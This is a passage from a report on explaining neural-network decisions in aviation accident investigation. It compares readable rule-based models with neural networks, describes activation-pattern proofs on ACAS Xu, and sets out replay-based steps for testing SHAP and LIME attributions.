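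The main objection to using readable rules instead of neural networks is that they work poorly for images. A landing-distance model can use rules about tailwind and runway state, but a rule about the brightness of a single pixel means nothing to a person, and neural networks recognise objects far better than such rules do. Rudin proposes building readable steps into the network itself. She and her colleagues trained networks to identify bird species by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of stored examples, and lost only a few percentage points of accuracy. A person can see which examples matched, but not necessarily why the network treated two patches as similar.

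Her argument is therefore strong for functions such as overrun warnings and diversion advice, and weaker for traffic detection. ACAS Xu falls in between. Its lookup table is too large to read through, but an investigator can look up the entry for one encounter and compare it with the network's output. If they differ, the network's approximation of the table is at fault. Otherwise, the investigator should examine how the engineers calculated the table.

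#### A comparison on emergency diversions

*Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions* (Quintero Guzman, Suchan and Djartov, 2026) compared readable and unreadable models on the choice of a diversion airport, using data from an online survey of 46 professional pilots. In each of 12 scenarios, the pilots ranked three airports using seven factors: distance, expected landing performance, spare landing distance, crosswind, tailwind, remaining fuel and number of runways. The models therefore had 21 inputs, seven for each airport.

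Twelve scenarios were too few to train a model, so the researchers combined the airports into 7,140 new scenarios. They matched each new scenario to the most similar original and used the pilots' rankings from that original to calculate the preferred airport. They then trained a neural network and two systems that learn rules of the form "if these conditions hold, choose this airport".

| Model | Form of its rules | Accuracy |
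|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, with ellipsoids | The 21 inputs fall inside a curved region | 86.34% |
| Neural network | None | 82.20% |
| Rule-based, with rectangles | Each input falls between a lower and an upper limit | 78.33% |

A pilot could understand a rule that sets limits on crosswind and landing distance, but the model with such rules was the least accurate. The most accurate model defines each region by a centre and a shape in 21 dimensions. If the region can tilt in any direction, as the study describes, a single rule needs 252 numbers. Quintero Guzman and colleagues acknowledge that these regions are difficult to interpret, but consider the model much more transparent than the neural network.

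The accuracy figures are also weak evidence about pilots' decisions. The number of scenarios, 7,140, equals the number of ways to choose three airports from the 36 in the survey, so the random split would have put the same airports in both the training and test data. The correct answers came from a formula, so the models were mainly learning to reproduce it. The researchers plan to use real flight data and to test how pilots interact with the system.

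#### Turning a network into rules afterwards

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) evolves a set of readable rules to imitate a trained network. The method favours rules that give the same answers as the network, and can also favour shorter sets. It can work without the original training data by running the network on randomly generated inputs, which would help if a manufacturer had lost that data. The researchers tested it on medical records.

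Such rules could help an investigator decide where to look, but they are a second model. Rules that match the network's output in 98 cases out of 100 could still give a different output for the accident flight, perhaps because that flight was unusual. An investigator can check whether the outputs match for that flight, but a match does not prove that the network reached its output in the same way.

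### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also examine the signals between a network's input and output. Gopinath and colleagues recorded which units were on or off in an ACAS Xu network for 384,221 encounters. One pattern in the fifth of its six layers occurred in 109,417 of these encounters, and the network gave the advisory "clear of conflict" in all of them. They then used a solver to prove, in less than five minutes, that a narrower version of the pattern guaranteed that advisory.

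Such patterns can make other proofs easier. A direct check that the network always gave "clear of conflict" across one large range of encounters had not finished after 12 hours. The researchers used the internal pattern to divide the problem into parts they could check in parallel, and the longest check took 2 hours and 10 minutes. *Prophecy* (2025) continues this approach with rules based on the values of units after the network's third layer.

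A 2026 aviation study by Valentin and colleagues separated a vision network's signals about a runway's shape from its signals about the general look of the picture. After a bad landing, an investigator could compare the runway-shape signals on that flight with those on normal approaches. Unusual values would be a clue, but not proof that they changed the output. To test that, the investigator could replace them with normal values and rerun the rest of the network.

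### How attributions could enter an investigation

No aviation authority is known to have published a procedure for using SHAP or LIME after an accident. The steps below draw on the evidence on faithfulness, the known weaknesses of attributions and the alternatives above. They use attributions to generate hypotheses and replay to test them.

1. **Reproduce the recorded output.** If the unaltered replay gives a different output, find out why before calculating any attributions.
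2. **Define the comparison.** Write down which output needs explaining and choose the reference data to suit the question.
3. **Repeat the calculation.** Use exact Shapley values where there are few enough inputs. Otherwise, vary the random seed, the sample size and, for LIME, the width of the neighbourhood.
4. **Compare methods.** Put every feature that ranks highly under any reasonable method or setting on the list to test. Disagreement makes the list longer, and agreement does not remove the need for a test.
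5. **Confirm each finding by altered replay.** Change the listed features to realistic values, alone and in pairs. Test some low-ranked and randomly chosen features as well, in case the attributions missed something.
6. **Look for the same behaviour elsewhere.** Run the network on recordings from other flights to find out whether the weakness affects more than one decision.

In the go-around example, using the airline's past flights as the reference gave the wet runway a score of 0.18, and excess speed and the tailwind 0.15 each, so the investigator would suspect the wet runway first. Replaying the case with a dry runway does not change the advice, so the investigator rejects that hypothesis, and further replays point to the speed and the tailwind instead. The misleading ranking adds one replay to the investigation but does not affect the findings.

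With only three inputs, the investigator could have skipped SHAP and tested them all. Attributions are more useful when realistic changes take a lot of work. If a camera image has 100 patches and it takes an hour to replace one convincingly with real sky, testing them all would take 100 hours. Testing five patches picked out by an attribution, plus five random ones for comparison, would take ten. The important patch could be among the 90 left untested, so finding no effect from any of the ten would not rule out a fault in the network.

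The accident report should state the replay result as the finding, for example, "With the recorded tailwind replaced by calm air and all other inputs unchanged, the network gave no advice." The attributions should go in an appendix with their settings, the reference data and the hypotheses that failed, so that the manufacturer or another laboratory can repeat the work.
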